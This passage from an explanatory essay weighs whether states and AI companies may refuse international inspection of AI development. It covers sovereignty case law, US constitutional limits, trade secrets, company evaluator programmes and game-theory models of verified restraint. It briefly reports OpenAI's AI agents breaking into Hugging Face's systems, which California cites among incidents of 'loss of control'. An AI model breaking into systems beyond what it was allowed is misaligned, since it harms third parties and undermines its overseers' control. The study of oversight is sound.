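States can also change the default. Governments disliked the result in *Lotus* and later agreed by treaty that, after a collision on the high seas, only the ship's flag state or the accused officer's own state may prosecute. The words "or otherwise" in *Nicaragua* also allow for consent without a treaty. In 1974, for example, the ICJ held that France had bound itself by publicly stating that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere.

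A right to refuse inspection does not protect a state from the consequences of refusing. The *Nicaragua* court did not regard the American trade embargo and aid cuts as a breach of the customary rule against intervention, although it found that the embargo violated a friendship treaty between the two countries. By that reasoning, chip-producing states that stopped supplying a country that refused inspection would probably not violate its sovereignty, but they might violate a trade agreement.

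If the Security Council finds a threat to peace, it can order a state to admit inspectors. The United States and China, as two of its five permanent members, can each veto such an order, so this exception is less of a threat to them than to almost any other state.

### Existing exemptions for national security

Governments that have accepted binding AI rules have usually kept defence out of them. Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act excludes AI systems that are placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The exclusion applies whether a ministry or a private contractor does the work. The article also leaves member states' powers over national security unchanged.

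Because the exemption applies only to systems used "exclusively" for military purposes, selling a model to an army does not exempt it from the Act if the company also sells it to a hospital. In the invented case from the start, a law of this kind would cover Halvard's freight planner. It would not cover Norland's hacking model, the more dangerous of the two, as long as the defence ministry used it only for military purposes.

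The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened an AI convention for signature in 2024. Under Article 3, parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, though those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law. The convention does not cover national defence. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance also excludes military uses, which CSIS says is because states prefer to discuss them in separate security forums.

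These exemptions are good evidence of what governments will sign, but weaker evidence that defence must always stay closed to inspectors. Both European texts come from organisations that could not easily have covered defence. The EU's founding treaties reserve national security to the member states, and the Council of Europe's statute excludes national defence from its work. Arms-control treaties exist to regulate defence, and some of them admit inspectors to military sites.

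### Voters, secrets and distrust

A treaty could change the legal default, so defenders of refusal also need reasons not to sign one.

One reason is that people who live under a rule should be able to remove those who make it, which is roughly what Kratsios means by "local". Americans can vote out a Congress that regulates AI badly, but not the head of an international agency or the foreign governments on its board. Under MIRI's draft treaty, the head of the technical body could lower the training limits for 30 days without the executive council's agreement, so a company in Texas might have to stop work because of a decision by an official Texans had no part in choosing.

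This argument is strongest against treaties that let officials change the rules. It is much weaker against inspectors who only check a fixed rule, because the voters' representatives have already accepted that rule. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators voting must approve a treaty before the president can ratify it, a larger majority than most domestic laws need. A government that does not hold competitive elections can hardly use the argument. Voters in other countries have no say in a refusal, and neither do the patients endangered by Norland's model.

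The national security argument is harder to answer. A government's first duty is to defend its people, and AI already matters to intelligence and cyberwarfare. An inspector who learns what a military model can do may also learn how to defeat it. Unlike a missile, a model is a file that a spy can copy in full, and no later apology or expulsion would undo the loss. If a rival keeps an undeclared site, the state that complied has admitted inspectors and gained little.

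Refusing inspection also carries a security risk, because a government that cannot see its rival's programme may assume the worst and speed up its own. Whether refusal or inspection is more dangerous depends on how much an inspector has to see. Governments can also easily abuse the security argument. At the Security Council, Ma objected to "overstretching the concept of national security", apparently with American export controls in mind. Outsiders have particular trouble detecting an overstretched claim when a government uses it to keep inspectors out, because they cannot test the claim without the access being refused.

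The United States and Russia both distrust international bodies, but for different reasons. The Trump administration complained in its AI Action Plan that Chinese companies had influenced international efforts by trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Russia's representative told the Security Council that it had "a clear and unnatural overrepresentation of Western states" and asked who would decide which uses of AI are responsible. Russia nevertheless wants the UN to coordinate AI matters through bodies open to every state. These complaints are mostly about who controls a particular body, and different membership or voting rules might address some of them.

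Kratsios told the Security Council that overregulation encourages centralisation and increases the danger that AI will serve "tyranny and conquest". Changing who sits on an inspection body would not remove this deeper worry. An authority that could enter any data centre and stop any training run would be an attractive target for capture. If governments stay independent, each can decline to copy the others' mistakes. This is a serious argument for keeping power divided, but it works best for mistakes whose effects stay in the country that makes them, and the people who most want inspection think the effects of the worst AI accidents would cross borders.

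### Unequal treatment and India's refusal

Many governments remember that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) let some states keep nuclear weapons while requiring others to accept inspections. The treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified. Every other party had to give up nuclear weapons and accept safeguards, the checks by which the International Atomic Energy Agency confirms that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The five promised to negotiate towards disarmament in good faith, but the treaty set no deadline. They have since let the agency inspect some civilian sites, though the treaty does not require them to.

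India refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1965 it and seven other non-aligned states had sponsored a UN resolution calling for an acceptable balance of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear powers, and India did not think the treaty provided one. China, with which India had fought a war in 1962, had tested its first bomb in 1964 and so qualified for the privileges the treaty gave nuclear powers. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and several weapons in 1998. Jaswant Singh, who soon afterwards became foreign minister, defended the 1998 tests in an article titled *Against Nuclear Apartheid*.

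India's complaint about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was fair, but it also suited India's wish to keep the option of a bomb. India still accepted inspections at some imported reactors, and after a deal with the United States it opened more of its civilian plants to inspectors from 2009 while keeping its military ones closed. Most other states joined the treaty despite its unequal terms, presumably because they thought a world with fewer nuclear powers was worth accepting them.

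A cap on AI training could similarly divide countries that already have the technology from those that come to it later. If the cap were 10²⁴ FLOP, companies that had already trained larger models would keep their experience and perhaps the models, while a country that started later could not legally catch up. MIRI's draft also lets the United States and China use their seats on its executive council to block challenge inspections of themselves, a power India would lack if it joined without a seat.

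Fear of a lasting divide is already widespread. Algeria's foreign minister told the Security Council that Africa has 18 per cent of the world's people and 1 per cent of its capacity to store and process data. Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism", and Pakistan's defence minister said that AI must not become a tool of coercion or technological monopoly. Xi has also warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices", according to The Daily Jagran (2026).

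Most of these speakers wanted more international governance. Sierra Leone's foreign minister asked for a global framework because a few countries and companies hold so much power. Inspectors would spend most of their time in the countries that own the chips. A state with no large data centre has little for them to visit, so the limits on training would burden it more than the inspections would. Unequal terms are a good reason for a poorer state to reject a treaty, or to demand a council seat and a share of the benefits before it signs. They give the United States no reason to keep its own sites closed, and China could raise this objection only if the terms treated it worse than its rivals.

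### What "sovereign AI" adds

Governments that worry about the divide are now buying technology that both powers describe as sovereign. In New Delhi, Kratsios defined "real AI sovereignty" as "owning and using best-in-class technology for the benefit of your people". Under his approach, a country would buy American chips, data centres and models, adapt them to its own languages and keep its sensitive data at home. He considered complete self-sufficiency unrealistic for any country. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presents this approach as the alternative to global governance.

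Beijing uses the word to favour different suppliers. Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reports that Beijing has promoted cheaper models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in pursuit of what it calls "algorithmic sovereignty". In August 2026, the foreign ministry appealed to "digital sovereignty" when asked about a letter in which Washington reportedly planned to warn partner countries against joining initiatives it considered incompatible with its own. A country can therefore have sovereign AI in either sense and still depend heavily on a foreign power.

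A state that buys a data centre at home can keep inspectors out of it, though its legal right to refuse inspection is the same as before. If it rents computing abroad instead, the country where the building stands decides whether to admit them. The supplier may still have some influence over a state that owns its site, by building location checks into the chips or withholding the next generation of them. If dozens of governments follow Kratsios's advice, an inspectorate that now needs the consent of a few states to see most of the world's advanced chips may need the consent of dozens.

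## The case that companies may refuse inspection

A government that joins a treaty still has to get the inspectors into buildings that companies own. Defenders of a company's right to refuse them entry cite property rights in trade secrets, protection from official searches, free speech and the freedom to run a business. They also warn that an inspector could leak a model's weights.

American law is the main test of these claims because most of the leading developers are American. A treaty would not remove constitutional objections. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), a case about the military trials of two civilians on American bases abroad, four Supreme Court justices reasoned that no agreement with a foreign country can free the US government from constitutional limits. Courts have generally followed that view since.

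Limits on inspection protect more than profits, because an official who can enter any business at will can punish a critic of the government or pass what he sees to a competitor. A company that can't protect its secrets also has less reason to spend money on research. This argument holds whether or not companies matter morally in themselves, because the abuse would harm their owners, staff and customers.

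### Warrants for inspections

In September 1975 a federal safety inspector asked to inspect the working areas of Barlow's, a plumbing and electrical firm in Pocatello, Idaho, although nobody had complained about it. The firm's president asked for a warrant and, when the inspector had none, refused him entry. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court sided with the firm by five votes to three. The Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches, covers business premises as well as homes, so Congress could not give safety inspectors a general power to enter without a warrant.

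The same judgment makes the warrant fairly easy to get. An agency does not need to suspect a violation if it can show a judge that it chose the firm under a neutral plan, for example by industry and number of employees. An AI inspectorate that visited every site with more than 10,000 chips, or drew sites by lot, could probably meet that standard. It could also get the warrant before the company knew of the visit.

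Some trades do not get even this protection. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police entered a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant, checked the vehicles and found stolen ones. The court upheld the search by six votes to three because junkyards were a closely regulated business. For such searches to be allowed, the government must have a substantial interest in regulating the trade, inspections without a warrant must be necessary, and owners must be able to learn from the law what to expect. The law must also limit the officials' discretion.

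Congress could try to meet those conditions for AI, pointing out that an operator can delete a log in seconds. But in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the court said it had only ever treated four industries as closely regulated: liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards. It refused to add hotels, which cities have regulated for centuries. AI developers have almost no such history, so relying on *Burger* would be risky when warrants are available.

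Warrants would be harder to get for the challenge inspections of suspected sites in MIRI's draft treaty. The 24-hour deadline leaves enough time to find a judge, but the judge would want either a neutral inspection plan or some evidence of a violation. A foreign government's only evidence might be secret intelligence that it does not want to show an American court.

Companies might also be owed compensation if inspectors stay on their premises permanently. California used to let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that this was a taking of the farmers' property, for which the Constitution requires compensation. A resident inspector would be present far more often. The court added that ordinary health and safety inspections would generally not count as takings, particularly where the government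 grants a permit in return for access. Congress should therefore make access a condition of a licence to train large models.

Protection from searches gives a company control over the paperwork and scope of an inspection, and the company can force the government to justify a visit before a judge, but it cannot keep out a properly authorised inspector.

### Trade secrets as property

A company has a stronger argument about what inspectors do with what they learn. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) concerned test data that the chemical company Monsanto had given to the Environmental Protection Agency to sell its pesticides. Congress later let the agency publish some of the data submitted by companies and use such data when considering competitors' applications. The Supreme Court agreed with Monsanto that a trade secret can be property, and that the government may have to pay for destroying it.

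Monsanto's protection depended on the law in force when it submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978 the statute guaranteed confidentiality, so using or disclosing data from those years in breach of the guarantee would be a taking. After 1978 Monsanto knew that the agency might use and publish its data but submitted them anyway in exchange for the right to sell its products, so it had no takings claim for those data. Even where there was a taking, Monsanto could claim money but could not stop the agency from using or disclosing the data.

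In the invented case, Halvard's inspector also works for its competitor. If Halvard were an American company and the government let Halvard's secrets reach that competitor, it could use *Monsanto* to seek compensation. It could not use the judgment to keep inspectors out. The compensation might be enormous for a leading AI model, so the government would have good reason to choose inspectors carefully. A treaty would also need to settle who pays when another country's inspector leaks the secrets.

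Congress cannot avoid the problem simply by announcing that it will no longer protect trade secrets. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies list the ingredients of each brand and allowed the state to publish the lists. The right to keep selling cigarettes was not a fair exchange for losing their recipes. A law that made AI developers publish their training methods could fail in the same way, but a court would be much less likely to strike down a law that let a few inspectors see the methods confidentially.

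Elon Musk's company xAI is using the same argument against California. A state law in force since 1 January 2026 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. xAI sued in late December 2025, claiming that the law takes its trade secrets, compels it to speak and is too vague. In March 2026 a federal district judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, partly because xAI had described its secrets only in general terms. That ruling was preliminary, so xAI could still win, but the judgment would concern publication, which an inspection does not require.

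Once an agency holds a company's records, competitors may ask for them. AT&T gave the Federal Communications Commission documents during an inquiry into possible overcharging under a schools programme, and a trade association of its competitors requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. AT&T relied on the Act's exemption for "personal privacy". The US Supreme Court held 8–0 in *FCC v. AT&T* (2011) that the phrase does not cover companies.

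The ruling interprets one statute and does not decide whether companies have any right to privacy under the Constitution. It also barely weakens protection for their secrets, because a separate exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Companies lose an extra defence for material that is merely embarrassing, such as an email in which a manager dismisses a safety warning.

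### Free speech

Two lines of cases support a company that objects to inspection on free-speech grounds. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The amendment also limits the government's power to compel speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), another appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social-media companies report to the state how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation. The reports required companies to take positions on disputed questions.

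An AI law that required developers to estimate in writing how likely their models were to cause a catastrophe might meet the same objection. Most inspections do not require such statements. An inspector who reads a serial number or clamps a probe around a power cable does not make anyone say anything, and governments routinely require businesses to keep factual records and hand them over.

Free speech matters more to the rules that inspectors would enforce than to inspection itself. MIRI's draft would ban some research and require permission for some training runs, and American courts are very reluctant to let officials approve expression in advance. The courts have not settled whether training a model is expression. If they decided that it is, they could strike down part of a treaty's implementing law under the First Amendment, and inspectors could then no longer enforce that part.

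### Freedom of enterprise and Montana's law

American courts once gave considerable weight to the claim that companies may run their businesses without interference. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours because it interfered with freedom of contract. The Court abandoned that approach in the late 1930s, and an ordinary economic law now needs only a rational connection to a legitimate aim. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights recognises a freedom to conduct a business, but only in accordance with EU and national law, and EU law already gives EU officials powers over AI providers.

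The companies' moral argument is better than their legal one. People who can try things without asking permission find uses that no official would have foreseen, and inspection burdens small firms more than large ones. Google can assign a team to deal with inspectors, but a start-up with 17 H100s, one more than MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored, may have fewer employees than that team. These are good reasons to set the threshold high and to pay small firms' costs, but they do little to justify a refusal by the largest developers.

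Montana wrote this argument into law in its Right to Compute Act of 2025, which treats the private ownership and use of computing as a matter of property and free expression. State and local authorities may restrict lawful uses only where the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, which is close to the strictest test that American courts apply. A Montana agency that wanted to inspect every data centre would have to show that no less restrictive measure would work.

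Montana's act does not bind the federal government. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court upheld a federal law that carried out a treaty with Britain on migratory birds, although Missouri claimed authority over the birds in its territory. A federal law that carried out an AI treaty would likewise override Montana's act, if the law were constitutional. The act matters more as a political signal, though it would be a real obstacle if Congress left AI regulation to the states.

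### Source code in trade agreements

Companies can also argue from trade law. Article 19.16 of the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA), in force since July 2020, covers software owned by a person or company from another member country. A member government may not demand the software's source code, or an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition of importing, selling or using the software. For example, Canada could not require an American developer to hand over its source code before letting Canadians use its model.

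The article's second paragraph removes much of this protection by letting a regulator or court require the code for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", as long as it guards against unauthorised disclosure. The word "specific" fits a visit to a particular company better than permanent monitoring of all of them. But the article gives American companies no protection against their own government, and it is doubtful whether a model's weights count as source code.

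Governments can also change their minds about such clauses. In October 2023 the Biden administration withdrew its support for a similar rule in talks at the World Trade Organization because it wanted more room to regulate technology companies. A later AI treaty between the United States, Mexico and Canada could state that inspections under it do not breach the USMCA.

### Leaked weights and Nvidia's refusal

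Of the harms companies could cite in objecting to inspection, theft of a model's weights is the one a court could do least to repair. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which an inspector could carry on a pocket-sized drive. Whoever obtained the file could run the model without the developer's safeguards. Compensation would help the shareholders but would not protect anyone from misuse of the copies. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online.

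A company can therefore refuse inspectors in the public interest as well as its own. This argument is strongest against the provision in MIRI's draft treaty that lets its technical body demand copies of models. It is much weaker against power sensors or chip counts, which don't require access to the weights. A company's own staff can steal weights too, so the risk of theft with inspectors should be compared with the risk without them. If the weights are so dangerous, outsiders also have good reason to check how well the company guards them.

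Nvidia, which designs most of the leading AI chips, has made a related objection to hardware controls. Members of the US Congress had proposed that exported chips should carry location checks. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market within American export limits. On 5 August Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He argued that hackers would eventually find any hidden means of control, and that customers would stop trusting American technology.

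Nvidia had a commercial reason to reassure Beijing, but the security argument is sound for a switch that can disable thousands of chips at once. It is weaker for some other forms of monitoring, such as a location check that the owner knows about, which cannot turn anything off. In December 2025 Nvidia itself described optional software that lets data-centre operators track their chips, including their location. An inspector could not rely on a tool that operators may leave uninstalled, and if it were mandatory, Chinese buyers would still have to be convinced that it contained nothing else.

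### The White House Accord

The same companies have agreed to some outside review. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI and with OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. The accord is one page long, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes. Each company promises controls on its own models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive the reports.

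Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also names no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and agree with it on what to test. A company that withdrew would break a public promise but no law. The signatories did concede that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

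### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

Amodei had gone further earlier in September by promising outside evaluators the same access as employees, and OpenAI made the same pledge. These embedded evaluators work inside a company for weeks or months. Anthropic started with METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

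Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR may publicly question them without revealing the redacted content. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive.

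Anthropic chose all these evaluators itself. It wrote that an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it assesses, but other ties can matter. METR accepts no payment for its work, though AI companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture, another of its evaluators, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that nobody should assess a company if they do other significant business with it.

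In an earlier project with such access, METR studied internal data and interviewed staff for about 11 weeks from mid-August to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, and concluded that the company's public risk report from August understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, and also thought it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

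Although Anthropic had invited METR to evaluate it, METR published findings that the company cannot have welcomed. Readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust, however, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, argued that the details would show competitors how to go faster and so increase the risk that worried METR, as ETV Bharat reports. That is a reasonable argument against publishing the evidence, but not against showing it to an inspector who keeps it confidential, as Anthropic had just done.

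### Embedded assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made his pledge after the company's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. On 16 November OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and wrote that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access."

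OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and decides on every request for further access. Transluce takes no payment. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which outsiders know least about. OpenAI can ask for redactions, but Transluce can tell the public if they seriously affected its conclusions. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report and is Transluce's last avenue of appeal in disputes about access.

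Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo may publish what employees tell the team only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

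Apollo can freely question only staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages either, as quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

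Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks more like contract work, because OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its findings. Such work is useful for making models safer, but it gives outsiders little evidence about whether OpenAI follows a rule.

Time limits give the companies further control. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, and the details of a fuller assessment planned for early 2027 have not been settled. An evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to avoid a quarrel with the company, even if the company never mentions future work. Under a treaty, another government or an international body would choose the inspector and receive the results, and the company could not end the visits by letting a contract run out. Companies that admit evaluators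 have shown that outsiders can see sensitive work, but they have not agreed to admit an inspector they did not choose and cannot replace.

### Orders from the home government

A company's own government can demand a great deal of it, whatever the company may refuse to foreigners. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a scaled-back version of Mythos, a model unusually good at breaking into computer systems. The Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic had to disable both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Andrea Miotti, who campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, gives this account in Persuasion. Anthropic presumably had to disable the models because it could not reliably tell foreign users from Americans at short notice.

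That order was much more intrusive than an inspection, because it took products off the market instead of checking how the company had made them. Yet in the same month the president had ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government could examine advanced models before release, according to Crowell & Moring.

Export controls can also force a company to refuse. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national generally counts as an export, even inside the United States. If the government applied those rules to a model's weights or training code, Anthropic could not lawfully show them to a Chinese inspector without a licence. If the United States joined an inspection treaty, that would presumably provide the permission, and Congress could then require companies to admit inspectors.

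Courts can also make a company open its files. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the case proceeds, the state's lawyers can demand internal documents and question staff under oath. OpenAI can ask the judge to keep trade secrets sealed or reject excessive demands, but it cannot choose which employees the state may question.

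## The case for inspection by agreement

Advocates of inspection by agreement accept most of what defenders of refusal say about the law, including that foreign inspectors need a state's consent and that companies answer to their own governments. But they describe joining an inspection treaty as one of the proper uses of sovereignty, whereas defenders of refusal tend to describe it as a loss of sovereignty.

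### The *Wimbledon* judgment

In March 1921 the British steamship *Wimbledon* reached the Kiel Canal in Germany with munitions for Poland, which had been fighting Soviet Russia. The Treaty of Versailles obliged Germany to keep the canal open to ships of every nation at peace with it, but German officials turned the ship away. Germany argued that it had to stay neutral between Poland and Russia, and that the treaty could not take away such a basic sovereign right. In August 1923 the Permanent Court of International Justice rejected that defence by nine votes to three and ordered Germany to pay compensation.

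The judges accepted that a treaty restricts how a state uses its sovereign rights, but they declined to call this an abandonment of sovereignty, because "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty." An adult who can sign a contract has more legal power than a child who can't, even though each contract limits what the adult may do afterwards. A government that could not promise to admit inspectors would have nothing to offer a rival in return for inspecting the rival's data centres. When Kratsios warns of "a sacrifice of national self-determination", he therefore needs to show that a particular promise is a bad one, not just that it is binding.

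By the same reasoning, a state that signed an inspection agreement and later turned inspectors away could not defend itself by citing its sovereignty, just as Germany could not.

*Wimbledon* is also an awkward basis for a theory of consent, because Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles under threat of invasion. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if one side obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter. The convention does not mention economic pressure, which may matter more for AI. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual agreement. A treaty that China signed under such a threat would probably be valid, but Chinese officials might still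 feel coerced and withdraw as soon as China could withstand the trade restrictions.

### Sovereignty as membership

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes took the argument further in *The New Sovereignty* (1995) by arguing that hardly any state could still achieve its aims in isolation. For most governments, sovereignty had come to mean being a member in good standing of the treaties and organisations through which states manage trade, aviation, health and security. On this view, a state that stays out of an AI agreement avoids inspection but loses its say in rules that will affect it anyway.

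The Chayeses also argued that governments usually break treaties because the wording is unclear, they lack the money or skill to comply, or they need more time. In their view, governments seldom cheat because they have calculated that it would benefit them. If so, reports, inspections and discussion would achieve more than punishment, and an inspector would be partly an adviser.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that states may comply so well because most treaties require them to do little more than they would have done anyway. They argued that when a treaty requires a real sacrifice, states are more tempted to cheat and more enforcement is needed. A limit on training AI models would require such a sacrifice from the United States and China. Both are also large enough to stay outside many agreements without becoming isolated, so the prospect of membership alone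 is unlikely to persuade them to join.

### The bargain in numbers

Suppose each of two rival states can either restrain its AI programme or build as fast as possible, and neither can see what the other is doing. The payoffs below are invented. Higher numbers are better, and State A's payoff comes first in each pair.

| Without verification | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
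| **A builds** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 5 by building and only 3 by restraining. If B builds, A gets 1 by building and 0 by restraining. A therefore builds no matter what it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. Each gets 1, though each would have got 3 if both had restrained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), a paper for RAND, starts from a dilemma of this kind between the United States and China. In its model, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the two states end up sabotaging each other.

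Suppose inspectors detect secret building three times out of four, early enough for the other state to start building too. A state that cheats gets 1 if it is caught and 5 if it isn't, which averages 2. The state that kept its word averages 0.75.

| With verification | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0.75, 2 |
| **A builds** | 2, 0.75 | 1, 1 |

A state that expects its rival to restrain now does better by restraining too, since 3 is more than 2. If *p* is the chance of timely detection, cheating is worth 5 − 4*p* on average, which is less than 3 whenever *p* is above one half. Restraint can therefore be worthwhile even if inspectors often fail to detect cheating in time. But if inspection exposed secrets worth 1 to each state, restraint would be worth only 2 and would lose its advantage over cheating.

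Even with verification, the two states could still both build. A state that expects its rival to build does better by building too (a payoff of 1 rather than 0.75), so each needs some confidence that the other will keep the agreement. An article in Fortune (2026) compares global AI competition to this second kind of game, known as a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit each alone. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, go further and argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. With the payoffs used here, that is true only if each can rely on the other.

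The bargain may fail if one side expects a lead to be decisive. Suppose A believes that a secret head start would let it dominate B for good, and so values the head start at 25 instead of 5. With the same inspectors, cheating is now worth 7 on average to A. Restraint would be the better choice only if the inspectors detected cheating early enough in more than 92 per cent of cases.

Better inspectors might achieve that, but they could not help if A were so far ahead that it expected to win an open race. If A values a race at 4 and restraint at 3, it will prefer to race even when inspectors miss nothing. Daley accepts that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint where there is none. An article in Lawfare concludes, more hopefully, that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is, because it lets both powers reach transformative AI at about the same time and preserves the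 balance between them.

Much therefore depends on how long leaders expect a lead in AI to last. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that President Trump has said beating China is what matters most in the AI race. If he thinks the winner will stay ahead permanently, better sensors will not persuade him to sign an inspection agreement.

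### Daley's warning agreement

In his own example, Daley assumes that the two powers both keep developing AI, that neither expects a small lead to last, and that each would accept some monitoring to avoid being surprised by the other. His agreement would be less demanding than one requiring restraint, because it would permit training runs of any size, as long as developers declared the large ones in advance and let the other side monitor them.

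He doesn't specify the threshold, but if it were 10²⁶ FLOP, for example, a developer planning a run of that size would have to declare it before starting. National law would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A technical secretariat run jointly by the two governments would receive narrowly defined reports of chip use and compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring. If the evidence suggested an undeclared run, the secretariat would ask for managed access, meaning a visit under negotiated limits, with unrelated secrets covered or removed. The governments would have agreed beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and on the consequences, such as closer inspection or the loss of access to each other's markets.

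The secretariat would have to work fast. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100 in real training, the run would take about 58 days on 50,000 chips. If the secretariat noticed a discrepancy after two weeks and needed another two to arrange a visit, its inspectors would arrive about halfway through. With 500,000 chips, the run would take less than six days. Daley wants evidence to arrive during training, because a state that learns of a model only after its rival has trained and copied it has had no warning.

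Even governments that agree on all this must still decide how much uncertainty they will accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley regards both numbers as political judgments about acceptable uncertainty. The two governments never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify from a distance.

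In Just Security's *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), Martin and Kelly call for restraint as well as warning, and propose constraints that governments could verify, report on and submit to independent audit. Daley assumes that the two powers have a common interest and asks how they could monitor an agreement, while Martin and Kelly also try to show that the common interest exists. Their model needs more reliable checks than Daley's, because a state that has held back its own programme loses more if its rival cheats than a state that expected only a warning.

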